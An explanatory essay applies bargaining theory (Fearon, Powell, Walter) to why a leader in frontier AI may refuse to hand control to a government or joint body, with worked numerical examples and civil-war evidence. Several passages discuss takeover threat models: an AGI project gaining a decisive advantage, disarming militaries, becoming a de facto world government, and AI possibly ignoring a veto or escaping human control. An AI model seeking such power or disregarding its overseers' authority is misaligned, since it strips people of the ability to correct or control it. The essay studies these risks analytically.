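# Why the leader in advanced AI may refuse to hand over control: commitment problems and possible remedies

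## What is a handoff of AI control, and what is a commitment problem?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build these models. Heads of government, researchers and some of the companies' own executives have argued that the builders should not decide alone what happens to the technology. One possible answer is a handoff, in which the actor that controls frontier AI transfers that control to a government or a joint body. The leader is the company or state that has the most capable AI and would have to give up control. A laggard is a rival that is behind and wants control to be shared with it or passed to others. The receiving body is the government, consortium or international organization that would take over.

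A leader could benefit from a handoff, for instance if the alternative were a reckless race or a war. It may still refuse, because after the transfer it would have little power to make the receiving body keep its promises. Laggards have the reverse worry, that if they wait, the leader may get so far ahead that it no longer needs to offer them anything. Political scientists who study war call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one side will later have reason to break it and nothing can stop it. The parties lack a credible commitment, which is a promise that others believe because keeping it will be in the promiser's interest or because breaking it is impossible. Most of the theory concerns states, armies and territory, and few writers have applied it to AI handoffs.

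### What control consists of

Control over frontier AI has at least four parts. The first is the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds to an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The second is computing power, which includes the specialized chips, data centers and electricity needed to train a model and run it for users. The third is staff and know-how, which includes the researchers and engineers and what they know but have never written down. The fourth is the authority to train and deploy, which is the power to decide which models to build, who may use them and when to switch them off.

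These parts behave differently in a transfer. A leader can hand over its weights and keep a copy, so it gives up very little unless someone can confirm that it deleted its own files. Chips can be in only one place at a time and change hands like other equipment. Staff can resign. A single legal order can transfer authority while everything else stays in place, and something close to this happened in June 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*, the Trump administration issued a directive barring foreign nationals from using the newest models of the American company Anthropic, which took both offline to comply. Anthropic said that the government's concern, a potential security issue, did not warrant the step. The state had exercised part of the authority to deploy, while the weights, chips and staff stayed with the company.

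A small government stake in AI companies falls short of a handoff. Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*, described President Trump's interest in government stakes in American AI companies. A few days later, Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, relayed a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was floating a transfer of 5% of the equity in leading AI companies to US sovereign funds. A holding of that size would bring the public some of the profits, but it would not by itself let the government decide what the companies train or release.

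### Three kinds of handoff

In a handoff from a company to a state, a government takes over a private developer inside its own borders. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, by the journalist Ackerman (2026), called for this, and *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) examined how the US government might do it. The Takings Clause of the US Constitution requires "just compensation" for private property but does not otherwise limit what the government can seize, including corporate stock. In Porcaro's simplest case, a company has 100 million shares trading at $2. The government takes them all, pays the shareholders $200 million and controls the company. Shareholders could dispute the price in court, which sets this kind of handoff apart from any deal between states. That recourse protects their money, but a court would probably find it much harder to enforce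 a promise about how the government will use the models ten years later.

A state could also share control with a group of allies, though allies have so far requested much less than that. At the June 2026 summit of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, the French president Emmanuel Macron urged the United States not to keep cutting-edge AI to itself, as SecurityWeek reported, and asked for closer cooperation between the countries' security agencies. He also said that France would put more money into its own AI industry in case cooperation broke down. A related proposal would create a joint body made up only of laggards, so the leader would give nothing up. Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) backed a plan for "mid-sized economies" to develop frontier models jointly, on the grounds that countries without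 such models would otherwise have to choose between dependence and weakness.

The most demanding kind of handoff is from a state to a body that includes its rivals, such as an organization that gives both the United States and China a say over frontier AI. The nearest precedent, the American plan of 1946 to place atomic energy under international control, failed. Prospects in 2026 also look poor. At the United Nations that September, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026).

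One handoff may lead to another. A company that hands over its models to its own government has no guarantee that the government will not later pass them to a joint body on terms the company would never have accepted.

### Who holds frontier AI, and what others have asked of them

In December 2026, private companies control the most advanced AI. SecurityWeek placed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the most powerful of these companies and described the United States and China as the world's only two major AI powers. The leader is therefore an American company if the term means whoever runs the models, or the United States if it means whoever can give that company orders. In allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke of "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", away from states and toward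 a small number of firms and individuals.

As of mid-November 2026, no handoff of any kind appears to have taken place. Commentators have proposed nationalization and officials have discussed equity stakes, but no government or joint body has gained control of a frontier developer.

Governments and international bodies have made milder requests. On November 23, 2026, at the close of a summit in Barbados, Guterres called on states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks and to develop it within a year. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, went a little further. She agreed, when asked, that her government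 should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said that it should be a condition of the sale, as allAfrica reported. Even that would let Barbados control only its own customers' use of the models.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on November 9, 2026, takes a similar approach. In the published text (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026), developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate". They also promise to build in a way to halt any operations "within their control", even when a model is still in training or used only by the company's own staff. The developer therefore keeps control of the shutdown mechanism. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the document is too weak (Stanciuc,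 *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

Counts of the Paris call's signatories differ, partly because it stayed open to new endorsements. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, Government.nl lists nine of each, and two weeks later Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. Both published lists include OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google, the United States or China.

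None of these documents calls for a leader to give up weights, chips or staff. They cover only the authority to train and deploy, and mostly call for its holder to use it carefully and let others see how it is used. The same is true of the agreement that several executives signed with President Trump in September 2026, which The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) described as mainly self-regulation. A company's signature on any of them is weak evidence of how it would respond to a request to actually hand over control.

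### Fearon's puzzle

If a leader and its rivals are heading for a damaging contest, it seems odd that they would not settle. The political scientist Fearon (1995) raised this question about armed conflict in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War takes lives and money, and both sides know this beforehand. They could in principle agree in advance on something similar to whatever outcome the fighting would produce, and avoid those losses. A full explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides could not find a bargain that each preferred to fighting, not just that a state had something to gain.

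In Fearon's model, the numbers from 0 to 1 represent possible divisions of whatever is in dispute, such as the share of a territory that state A controls. If A and its opponent B fight, A wins with probability *p* and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs A an amount *c*<sub>A</sub> and B an amount *c*<sub>B</sub>, both greater than zero. On average, war is worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. Both states do better than war under any division that gives A more than *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and less than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width equals the combined cost of fighting.

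The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose a leader and a laggard contest control of frontier AI through sabotage, economic coercion or war. The leader would win with probability 0.7, and the contest would destroy 20% of the value at stake, leaving the winner 0.8 of the original value. The contest is therefore worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to the leader and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to the laggard. Any split that gives the leader between 0.56 and 0.76 is better for both. At 0.66, for instance, each side gets 0.10 more than it could expect from the contest. The leader should be willing to take 0.60, even though that is less than its 70% chance of winning, because a fight would reduce the value of the prize. In practice, its share might consist of votes in the receiving body, revenue and guaranteed access to the models. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

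The result assumes that both sides recognize that there is some true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently, that neither likes to gamble, and that the stakes can be divided. Fearon also treats each state as a single decision-maker, which leaves out the common case where leaders enjoy the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. This is a large simplification for AI companies, where founders, staff and shareholders may want different things.

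### Three reasons why bargains fail

Since a bargaining range nearly always exists, Fearon looked for reasons why rational states might still miss it, and he found three.

One is private information. States know things about their own strength and resolve that others do not, and they have an incentive to exaggerate to get a better deal. Fearon illustrates the effect with two parties who can divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight for the whole sum. With even odds, fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. If each feels certain of winning, fighting seems worth $80 to both, and no division of $100 can satisfy them. An AI developer likewise knows more than any outsider about its unreleased models, and may have reason to make them sound stronger or weaker than they are.

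Another is indivisible stakes, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. Fearon considers this the least convincing of the three, because states can usually add side payments, link one issue to another or draw lots. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Final authority over a training run may be hard to split, but money, votes and access are not, so indivisibility alone should seldom block a handoff. But a side payment spread over many years is itself a promise, and whoever controls the AI may later be able to stop paying.

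In Fearon's account, an inability to commit puts some bargains out of reach because at least one state "would have an incentive to renege on the terms". No higher authority can enforce agreements between states, but he insists that this explains nothing unless one can say exactly how it prevents a particular deal. In the AI example, suppose the parties agree that the leader will get a share of 0.66 and hand over its weights, chips and staff. The receiving body would then hold the assets that gave the leader its bargaining power. If the leader expects the body to cut its share to 0.50 a few years later, it will refuse the deal, because it could get 0.56 from a contest. This can happen even if nobody has lied or misjudged the odds.

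The laggard can face the same calculation. A leader that keeps control may sincerely offer the laggard 0.34, well above the 0.24 it could expect from a contest today, and then grow strong enough to withdraw the offer. The political scientist Robert Powell later derived the inefficiency condition, which specifies how large the change in power must be before the bargain fails.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all rivals and keep that position. Experts disagree on whether AI could give anyone such a lead. Lock-in is the point after which others can no longer undo an actor's position. It doesn't require dominance over everyone. For example, a member of a joint body could reach it with a veto that no later vote can remove. The body that receives control could also reach it, once the former leader's staff have moved and the former leader's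 data centers have fallen behind. The laggard therefore fears that the leader will lock in its position if there is no handoff, and the leader has to fear that the receiving body will do so once the handoff is complete.

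## How does a shift in power break a deal that both sides prefer?

A leader loses power by handing over control, and a laggard may lose power by waiting. Either loss can prevent a deal, but only if it is large compared with what the two sides would save by agreeing. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the loss must be. He assumed that both sides know each other's strength and aims, so ignorance could not explain a failure to agree. He thought ignorance was a poor explanation for some wars. In long civil wars, for instance, the fighters usually know each other's capabilities after a few years but keep fighting.

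Powell also reduced Fearon's three explanations to two by showing that indivisibility is a commitment problem. Suppose two states want a territory that can't be divided. They could draw lots, with odds that match their chances of winning a war, and both would do better than by fighting because the draw destroys nothing. But neither state can commit to accepting the result, since the loser could still go to war.

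### Powell's inefficiency condition

Each period, two actors, 1 and 2, divide a new benefit, such as a year's revenue and influence from frontier AI. Powell sets each period's benefit at 1. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures the actors' patience, so a benefit one period from now is worth δ times as much as the same benefit today. The whole stream is worth *B* = 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.9, *B* is 10.

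Neither actor can bind itself to a later division of the stream. Each can use some form of power to lock in an expected share, but doing so destroys part of the stream. The amounts the actors can lock in at time *t*, which Powell writes as *M*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) and *M*<sub>2</sub>(*t*), change over time. War is one way to lock in a share. Powell's other examples include coups and politicians who shield a policy from their successors, so the argument also covers conflicts without armies.

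Suppose actor 1 is weak now and will be stronger in the next period. To avoid a fight, it must offer actor 2 at least *M*<sub>2</sub>(*t*), because actor 2 can get that much alone. Actor 1 can give up the whole of the current benefit, which is worth 1. Beyond that it can only make promises, and actor 2 will believe them only up to a point. From the next period on, actor 1 will be able to secure *M*<sub>1</sub>(*t*+1) by force and will never accept less, so at most *B* − *M*<sub>1</sub>(*t*+1) remains for actor 2. Actor 2 therefore prefers to fight if

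*M*<sub>2</sub>(*t*) > 1 + δ[*B* − *M*<sub>1</sub>(*t*+1)].

Since 1 + δ*B* equals *B*, the right side is the same as *B* − δ*M*<sub>1</sub>(*t*+1). Rearranging, and subtracting *M*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) from both sides, gives the inefficiency condition:

δ*M*<sub>1</sub>(*t*+1) − *M*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) > *B* − [*M*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) + *M*<sub>2</sub>(*t*)].

The left side measures how much actor 1's power grows in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two actors save by not fighting. If power grows by more than the surplus, bargaining is sure to fail. If it grows by less, a peaceful deal is possible but can still fail for other reasons.

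Slantchev (2014) gives a two-round version of the argument in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy* and points out that the deal would survive if the rising side could credibly promise to bargain later as if it had not become stronger.

### Preventive war in numbers

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. In Powell's version of Fearon's model, actor 1 wins a war with probability *p* now and *p* + Δ from the next period on. War destroys a share *d* of the benefit. Fighting now is worth *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − δ) to actor 1 and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)/(1 − δ) to actor 2.

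In the earlier AI example, one side would win a contest with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the contest would destroy 20% of the value. Suppose the weaker side is rising and δ is 0.9. If they fight now, the stronger, declining side gets 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6 and the rising side gets 2.4. The fight destroys the remaining 2 of the 10 available.

If the rising side's chance of winning increases by 0.4, to 0.7, it can lock in 5.6 from the next period on, which leaves at most 4.4 for its rival. Even if the declining side receives the whole benefit this period, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4.4 = 4.96. It would get 5.6 by fighting now, so it fights. If the chance increases by only 0.2, the rising side can lock in 4, which leaves up to 6. Waiting can then be worth as much as 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, and the deal can hold. The deal fails when the increase exceeds about 0.31.

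With the larger shift, the best offer is only 0.64 too low, about two-thirds of one year's benefit. The rising side would gain by paying the difference, but it can't, because it has already given up everything it has this year. A government that buys out an AI company may be able to pay many years' value at once, so this limit might not apply to it. But the former owners would still need to know that the same government will let them keep the money.

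The figure of 6.4 also depends on the declining side keeping all the savings from peace in later years. If the rising side keeps them, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 even with the smaller shift, and the declining side fights. In Fearon's original model, the rising state makes the demands and offers its rival just enough to prevent a war, so very patient states would fight over almost any shift.

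In this model, the declining side fears having to accept worse terms later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried about the growth of Russia's army. A stronger Russia could have pressed its interests in the Balkans without a war, and Germany's ally Austria would have had to accept it. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon doubts that this problem caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. But he thinks it made them more willing to risk war. Similarly, an AI company may refuse a handoff because it expects slightly worse terms at every renewal, without expecting the receiving body to seize its bank accounts or prosecute its staff.

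The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Slantchev divides the total change by the number of chances to renegotiate during the shift. In the example above, an increase of 0.4 breaks the deal if it comes in one year, but over four years it is only 0.1 a year, and the sides can adjust the terms as they go. Proposals to divide a handoff into steps rely on this effect.

Fearon notes that a rising state may also gain by giving away some of its new strength, since this can prevent an attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. When one power gained territory, the others expected to gain some too, and it sometimes let them.

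### When the prize is itself a source of power

In the preventive war model, power shifts for outside reasons such as economic growth. In a handoff, the agreement itself shifts power, because the assets that change hands are the source of each side's strength. The closest case in the theory is bargaining over strategic territory. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they believed he would use the islands to demand more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon suggests that Stalin's inability to commit to making no further demands may have contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

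Powell describes a 1996 paper in which Fearon modeled this kind of bargaining. In each round, one state proposes a division of territory and the other accepts it or fights. The proposer's chance of winning depends on how much territory it already holds. Fearon found that the two never fight as long as this chance rises smoothly with territory. This holds even though each concession makes the next one harder to refuse, which might seem to give the other state a reason to fight at the first demand. The proposer always asks for just enough to leave its opponent indifferent between giving in and fighting, so the opponent loses territory little by little and never reaches a point where war would be better.

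This changes if a side's chance of winning jumps when its territory reaches a certain point, such as a mountain pass, ridge or river in Powell's examples. The last strip of land before the pass is worth little in itself, but giving it up makes the other side much stronger at once, so a state may fight to keep it.

In Fearon's version, even a tiny jump in power can lead to war if the states are patient enough. Powell traces this to the assumption that war destroys a fixed amount, once. A very patient state barely notices a one-time loss next to an endless stream of benefits, so the loss does little to deter it from fighting. Powell thinks it is more natural to assume that war destroys a share *d* of the whole stream. For very patient states, the jump then has to be larger than *d*/(1 − *d*) to cause war. This threshold applies if the side losing power makes the offers and so keeps the gains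 from avoiding war. If the side gaining power makes the offers, a jump of any size can still cause war.

| Share of the value that a contest destroys (*d*) | Jump in the chance of winning above which the deal fails |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.43 |
| 40% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 1.00 |

Nobody has measured how power moves during an AI handoff, but there are reasons to expect sudden shifts. A receiving body can do little with chips but no competitive model, or with model weights but too few chips to run them, so most of the power may arrive with the last missing piece. Weights are also quick to copy, and a legal order can transfer authority in a day, though data centers and staff can move more gradually.

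A probability cannot rise by more than 1, so no jump is large enough to break the deal if a contest would destroy half the value or more. For many actors the limit is lower. A leader with a 0.7 chance of winning can lose at most 0.7, which is too small a drop to break the deal once a contest would destroy more than about 41% of the value. For a laggard with a 0.3 chance, the limit is about 23%. If the expected loss is between these two limits, the leader can have reason to refuse a handoff while the laggard has no reason to start a contest.

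### How beliefs about AI risk change the result

For AI, *d* has to include the damage from sabotage and conflict as well as the chance that a hurried race ends in catastrophe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, list three dangers of a race between the United States and China: a rival may get ahead, a war may break out, and humanity may lose control of the AI. They consider the third new in international relations. Unlike the other two, it would also be a loss for all sides.

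Suppose a leader believes that a race has a 10% chance of destroying everything and no other costs. It would reject a handoff that reduced its chance of winning by more than 11 percentage points. A leader that puts the risk at 50% could accept any reduction. Two companies with the same assets and the same offer could therefore respond in opposite ways, because whether a company has a commitment problem would depend on what it believes about AI risk.

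Several models of the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most tasks, suggest that the risks of AGI can encourage cooperation. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated program. When the gain from being first is larger than the perceived risk, both tend to accelerate. When the risk is larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a game in which both sides sabotage each other. Adding powerful new weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike makes the outcome worse, while adding existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

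Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it can trust the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Fairly weak assurances can be enough to prevent a race in a trust dilemma, but they think no realistic promise between states could change the incentives in a true prisoner's dilemma over national survival.

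*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, two players decide whether to deploy AGI first. With probability π, the AI is safe and worth *V*, of which the second mover gets a share *S*. If the AI is unsafe, both players lose *D*. The first mover also pays an investment cost *I*. Its expected payoff is (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the second mover's is *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*. The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it cancels when a player compares going first with going second. A player deploys once *V* exceeds *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π], however large *D* is.

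For example, let π be 0.5, *I* be 1, *D* be 10 and *S* be zero. A player without a rival would wait until *V* reached 12, because only then would the expected gain cover the risk. With a rival, it would deploy once *V* reached 2. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

Powell and Tan disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens if a player holds back. In Powell's model, an agreement prevents the destruction. Tan assumes the rival will deploy anyway, so restraint by one player doesn't make anybody safer. He notes that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race has begun, while his own players are already in one.

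The same algebra can cover both cases. Let *e* be the share of the value that AI would destroy even after a handoff. For very patient actors, the jump that breaks the deal becomes (*d* − *e*)/(1 − *d*). If a race would destroy half the value and a handoff would remove the danger entirely, the threshold is 1, as before. If a handoff would only reduce the expected loss from 50% to 40%, the threshold is 0.2. If it would make no difference, the threshold is zero, which matches Tan's result. Neither author gives this formula, but it shows that risk can help the deal only to the extent that a handoff would remove it. A leader that hands control to its own government while foreign rivals keep racing may remove very little of the risk.

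The threshold can be negative if the leader thinks the receiving body would be more reckless than itself. Tan describes a related "saviour premium", an added reason to go first for anyone who thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's. He finds this attitude in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. A leader with this attitude would refuse a handoff even if it would lose no power by handing over control. This is not strictly a commitment problem, because the leader doesn't prefer the deal. Strong fear of AI can therefore discourage a handoff as well as encourage one.

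### How well the assumptions fit AI

Like Fearon, Powell treats each side as a single actor in his main model, an assumption that fits AI companies poorly. He relaxes it in a separate model, where the faction in power may choose war to keep its hold on office. Abraham and colleagues also treat each side as a single actor, and they assume that governments steer what their companies do.

The condition also requires both sides to know the odds now and after the shift, which is hard in AI. As Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI capability the way intelligence services count planes or missiles, and tests of it are often unreliable. Two rivals could therefore each believe they would win.

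Uncertainty that both sides share can help, though. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the theory to foreign governments that fear an American lead. Those governments may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to threaten their survival. They may also expect any advantage to be temporary. Each of these beliefs reduces the shift they expect and so the reassurance they need. In the worked example, an increase of 0.4 that was certain to happen led to war. If there is only a 50% chance of that increase and otherwise nothing changes, waiting is worth up to 6.4 again and the deal can hold.

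Fearon himself doubts that AI will produce a large shift in military power between nuclear states. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that a state without AGI could still destroy some of an attacker's cities and would have many ways to preserve this ability. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state would keep considerable bargaining power after handing over control. His argument doesn't apply to a company facing its own government, because the company has no such deterrent.

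Keeping control and racing also only loosely resembles "fighting" in these models, where a war settles the division for good. A leader that refuses a handoff this year can reopen the talks next year. Racing is comparable to war only if it secures the leader an expected share of the future benefits. Refusal may be worth more than the models imply if the leader's advantage is growing, and less if rivals are catching up.

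Negotiating can also put a side at a disadvantage if it means slowing down. Powell shows that an advantage from striking first works like a shift in power, because a side that chooses to talk gives the other a chance to strike. Suppose going first raises a side's chance of winning by *f* and going second lowers it by the same amount. For patient actors, bargaining fails when 2*f* is greater than *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of the value that a contest would destroy. If *d* is 20%, an *f* of 0.13 is enough. A leader that had to pause training during the talks might think it was giving its rival a similar chance.

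Powell describes a second cause of war that doesn't require a shift in power. A state may attack because deterring its rival forever would cost more than one attempt to eliminate the threat. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the permanent cost of deterring the Soviet Union might push the United States into war or dictatorship. If a contest would destroy 20% of the value, and the parties to a handoff had to spend more than 20% of it every year watching and defending against each other, at least one of them would prefer the contest.

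For a handoff, the most important assumption in the formula is that a contest destroys the same share of the value, *d*, before and after the shift. A larger *d* makes the leader's alternative worse, but it also makes the receiving body more reluctant to start a fight over the leader's share later. The second effect may disappear once the leader has given up its weights, chips and staff, because the receiving body could then cut it off without a race or a war. Suppose a race today would destroy half the value, so that a leader with a 0.7 chance of winning can expect 0.35 a year from it. If the receiving body would lose only 5% of the value by cutting the leader off after the handoff, the leader cannot count on more than 0.05 a year, and it will refuse. It would still refuse if it expected a race to destroy 90% of the value, since its alternative would then be worth 0.07 a year.

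## Why can a receiving body not promise to protect the actor that handed over control?

Mistreating a former leader may cost the receiving body little from the start, and the cost may fall further every year.

### Why the promises are weak

A leader that hands over control gives away what it would need to enforce the deal. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter, 1997) describes the same problem in civil wars. To make peace, the sides in a civil war have to merge into one country with one army, whereas two states that make peace keep their armies, so a state that gets cheated is about as strong as it was before the treaty. Once a rebel group has disarmed, it can't punish a government that breaks the agreement and may not survive an attack. Both sides know this in advance, so they often keep fighting even after they have settled every other issue.

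Robert Mugabe, who led the black guerrillas in Rhodesia's civil war, said in 1977 that he would rather have his side hold the army and let the white prime minister, Ian Smith, have every seat in parliament than win a majority and leave Smith the army. A leader in AI could make a similar comparison between seats on a joint body's council and possession of the weights and chips. Walter thinks disarming gradually is of limited help, because each group eventually passes a point where it can no longer defend itself, and its opponent only has to wait for that.

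The people who make a promise may also not be the ones who must keep it. Governments lose elections, joint bodies admit new members, and a majority that wanted to protect the former leader can shrink. This is a type shift problem, in which an actor's intentions change after it has given sincere assurances. A charter can slow the process, but members can usually amend it. Even the same person sometimes changes course. In 1972, Sudan's President Jaafar Nimeiri made an agreement that ended the country's first civil war and gave the south its own regional government. In 1983 he broke the region up, and a second civil war followed.

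A company that sells itself can sue if the buyer breaks the contract. States have much weaker protection. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved accept its jurisdiction, and it depends on the UN Security Council to enforce its rulings. In 1986 it ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, and the United States then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. A body with a monopoly on the strongest AI could ignore a ruling at least as easily. A company can take its own government to court, but judges often defer to the government on national security and rely on it to carry out their orders.

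The company might not be able to start again either. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a scenario in which the US government brings AGI development into one project under its direct control. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept defense contracts. The report suggests that using these powers could amount to a ban on frontier training outside the project.

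Whatever the former leader keeps will probably lose value quickly. If it hides a copy of its best model, the receiving body will have trained a better one a year or two later. The former leader's researchers will have taught their methods to the body's staff or taken jobs there, and the chips in its remaining data centers will be out of date. Rebels are better off in this respect, since a buried rifle still works after ten years. Walter notes that most rebels expected their enemies to be able to hide weapons or buy new ones.

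Finally, a small group could take over the receiving body from within, without changing its charter. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a working note from the research organization Forethought, describes how the chief executive of a private company might do this by outwitting the board, colluding with it or ignoring it once the company had AGI. The director of an international project could try the same thing. If the director succeeded, the other member governments would lose control too, and could not uphold even excellent terms they had negotiated with the former leader.

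### The first AGI project as a world government

MacAskill and Hadshar mainly argue that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone planning it. Somebody has to decide which rules and values the AGI will follow. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would also settle unclear cases and decide when to change the rules. The board would then control the AGI's behavior and the systems that come after it.

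The next step depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence soon follows. The project could then gain a decisive strategic advantage. MacAskill and Hadshar's examples include automating more than 99% of the economy, building an army very rapidly and disarming every other military power without bloodshed. Other countries would then have only as much power as the project chose to give them.

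The two authors call these examples speculative. The likelihood of the outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid progress lasts and how much the project relies on outside suppliers. They think a private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its government can watch it and take it over by force. A government project has no such superior, but other countries could still threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips until they got access to the weights. A consortium of governments would be harder to restrain, since it would start with more military power, could contain the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer potential enemies outside.

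MacAskill and Hadshar would prefer a project with several member governments, so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. But as more countries join, fewer remain outside to help a leader that has handed over control if the other members decide to mistreat it.

Suppose the United States runs the leading project alone and agrees to share it, keeping 40% of the votes. It would still be the largest member by far, but the others could combine their 60% to rewrite the rules the AGI follows, including whose orders it obeys when the United States objects. In most organizations, an outvoted member loses one budget or one policy and can try again the next year. If the argument about AGI is right, one lost vote could decide all the later ones. A veto might prevent this, but only as long as the AI respects it.

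The proposal would also make the first arrangement temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a set number of years, as the members of the satellite consortium Intelsat did. This is meant to let people design a better permanent system once they have had more time to think and AGI to advise them. It may do so, but a former leader would have much less to bargain with in the second negotiation than in the first.

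They recommend "credible reassurances" for countries outside the project too, but don't explain how a project that powerful could make them credible. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, MacAskill tentatively favors an international project but lists the concentration of power among his main hesitations.

### What a former leader keeps

Unlike a disarmed rebel group, a state that hands over its AI still has its armed forces, its economy and its territory. If Fearon is right that AI will not cancel out nuclear deterrence, a receiving body could not simply impose its will on the United States or China. Many of the body's data centers would probably be in the former leader's territory, where the state's police could cut off the power or occupy the buildings.

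How well nuclear weapons would protect the former leader depends partly on whether a superintelligence could disarm nuclear powers without a fight, which nobody knows. Even if it could not, the weapons would protect against some kinds of mistreatment much better than others. A threat to use them may deter an invasion, but it is hard to believe as a response to slower access to the next model or a revenue share that drops from 50% to 45%. The data centers are more usable as leverage, because the former leader could shut one down over a fairly small dispute. But that gives the receiving body a reason to put its new data centers somewhere else.

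A company has no such forces, but it also has less to lose from a handoff, because its government could seize it just as easily beforehand. A company that expects the government to take over eventually may therefore accept weaker promises than a state would.

The receiving body may also need the former leader's help. Suppose the leader's engineers account for 30% of the value that AI produces each year. The body would lose 0.30 a year if the leader withdrew them, so it should be willing to pay up to that much to keep them working. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, a permanent payment of 0.30 a year is worth 3. A contest is worth 7(1 − *d*) to a leader with a 0.7 chance of winning, where *d* is the share of the value that the contest destroys. The leader would gain from a handoff if a contest would destroy more than about 57% of the value.

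This changes if the body's own staff learn to do the work. If the engineers' contribution halves every year, the payments are worth only about 0.55 in total, and the leader would accept only if a contest would destroy more than about 92%. The figures are invented, but they show how much depends on whether the body still needs the leader, and that partial protection can be enough for a leader that considers racing almost suicidal.

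### Civil wars and outside guarantees

No leader has tried a handoff, so the best evidence comes from actors who gave up weapons in exchange for promises. Walter's study covers 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990, selected mainly for having at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. It counts a settlement as successful if it came from real bargaining, left the opposition intact and kept the peace for at least five years. Eight wars ended this way, and one side won the other 33 outright. By comparison, 55% of wars between states ended through negotiation, against 20% of civil wars.

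Walter attributes the successful settlements to outside guarantors, foreign powers that promised to protect both sides while they carried out the treaty.

| Civil wars, 1940–1990 | Number | Ended in a lasting settlement |
|---|---|---|
| With an outside guarantee | 6 | 6 (100%) |
| Without one | 35 | 2 (6%) |
| Without one, but with serious negotiations | 11 | 2 (18%) |

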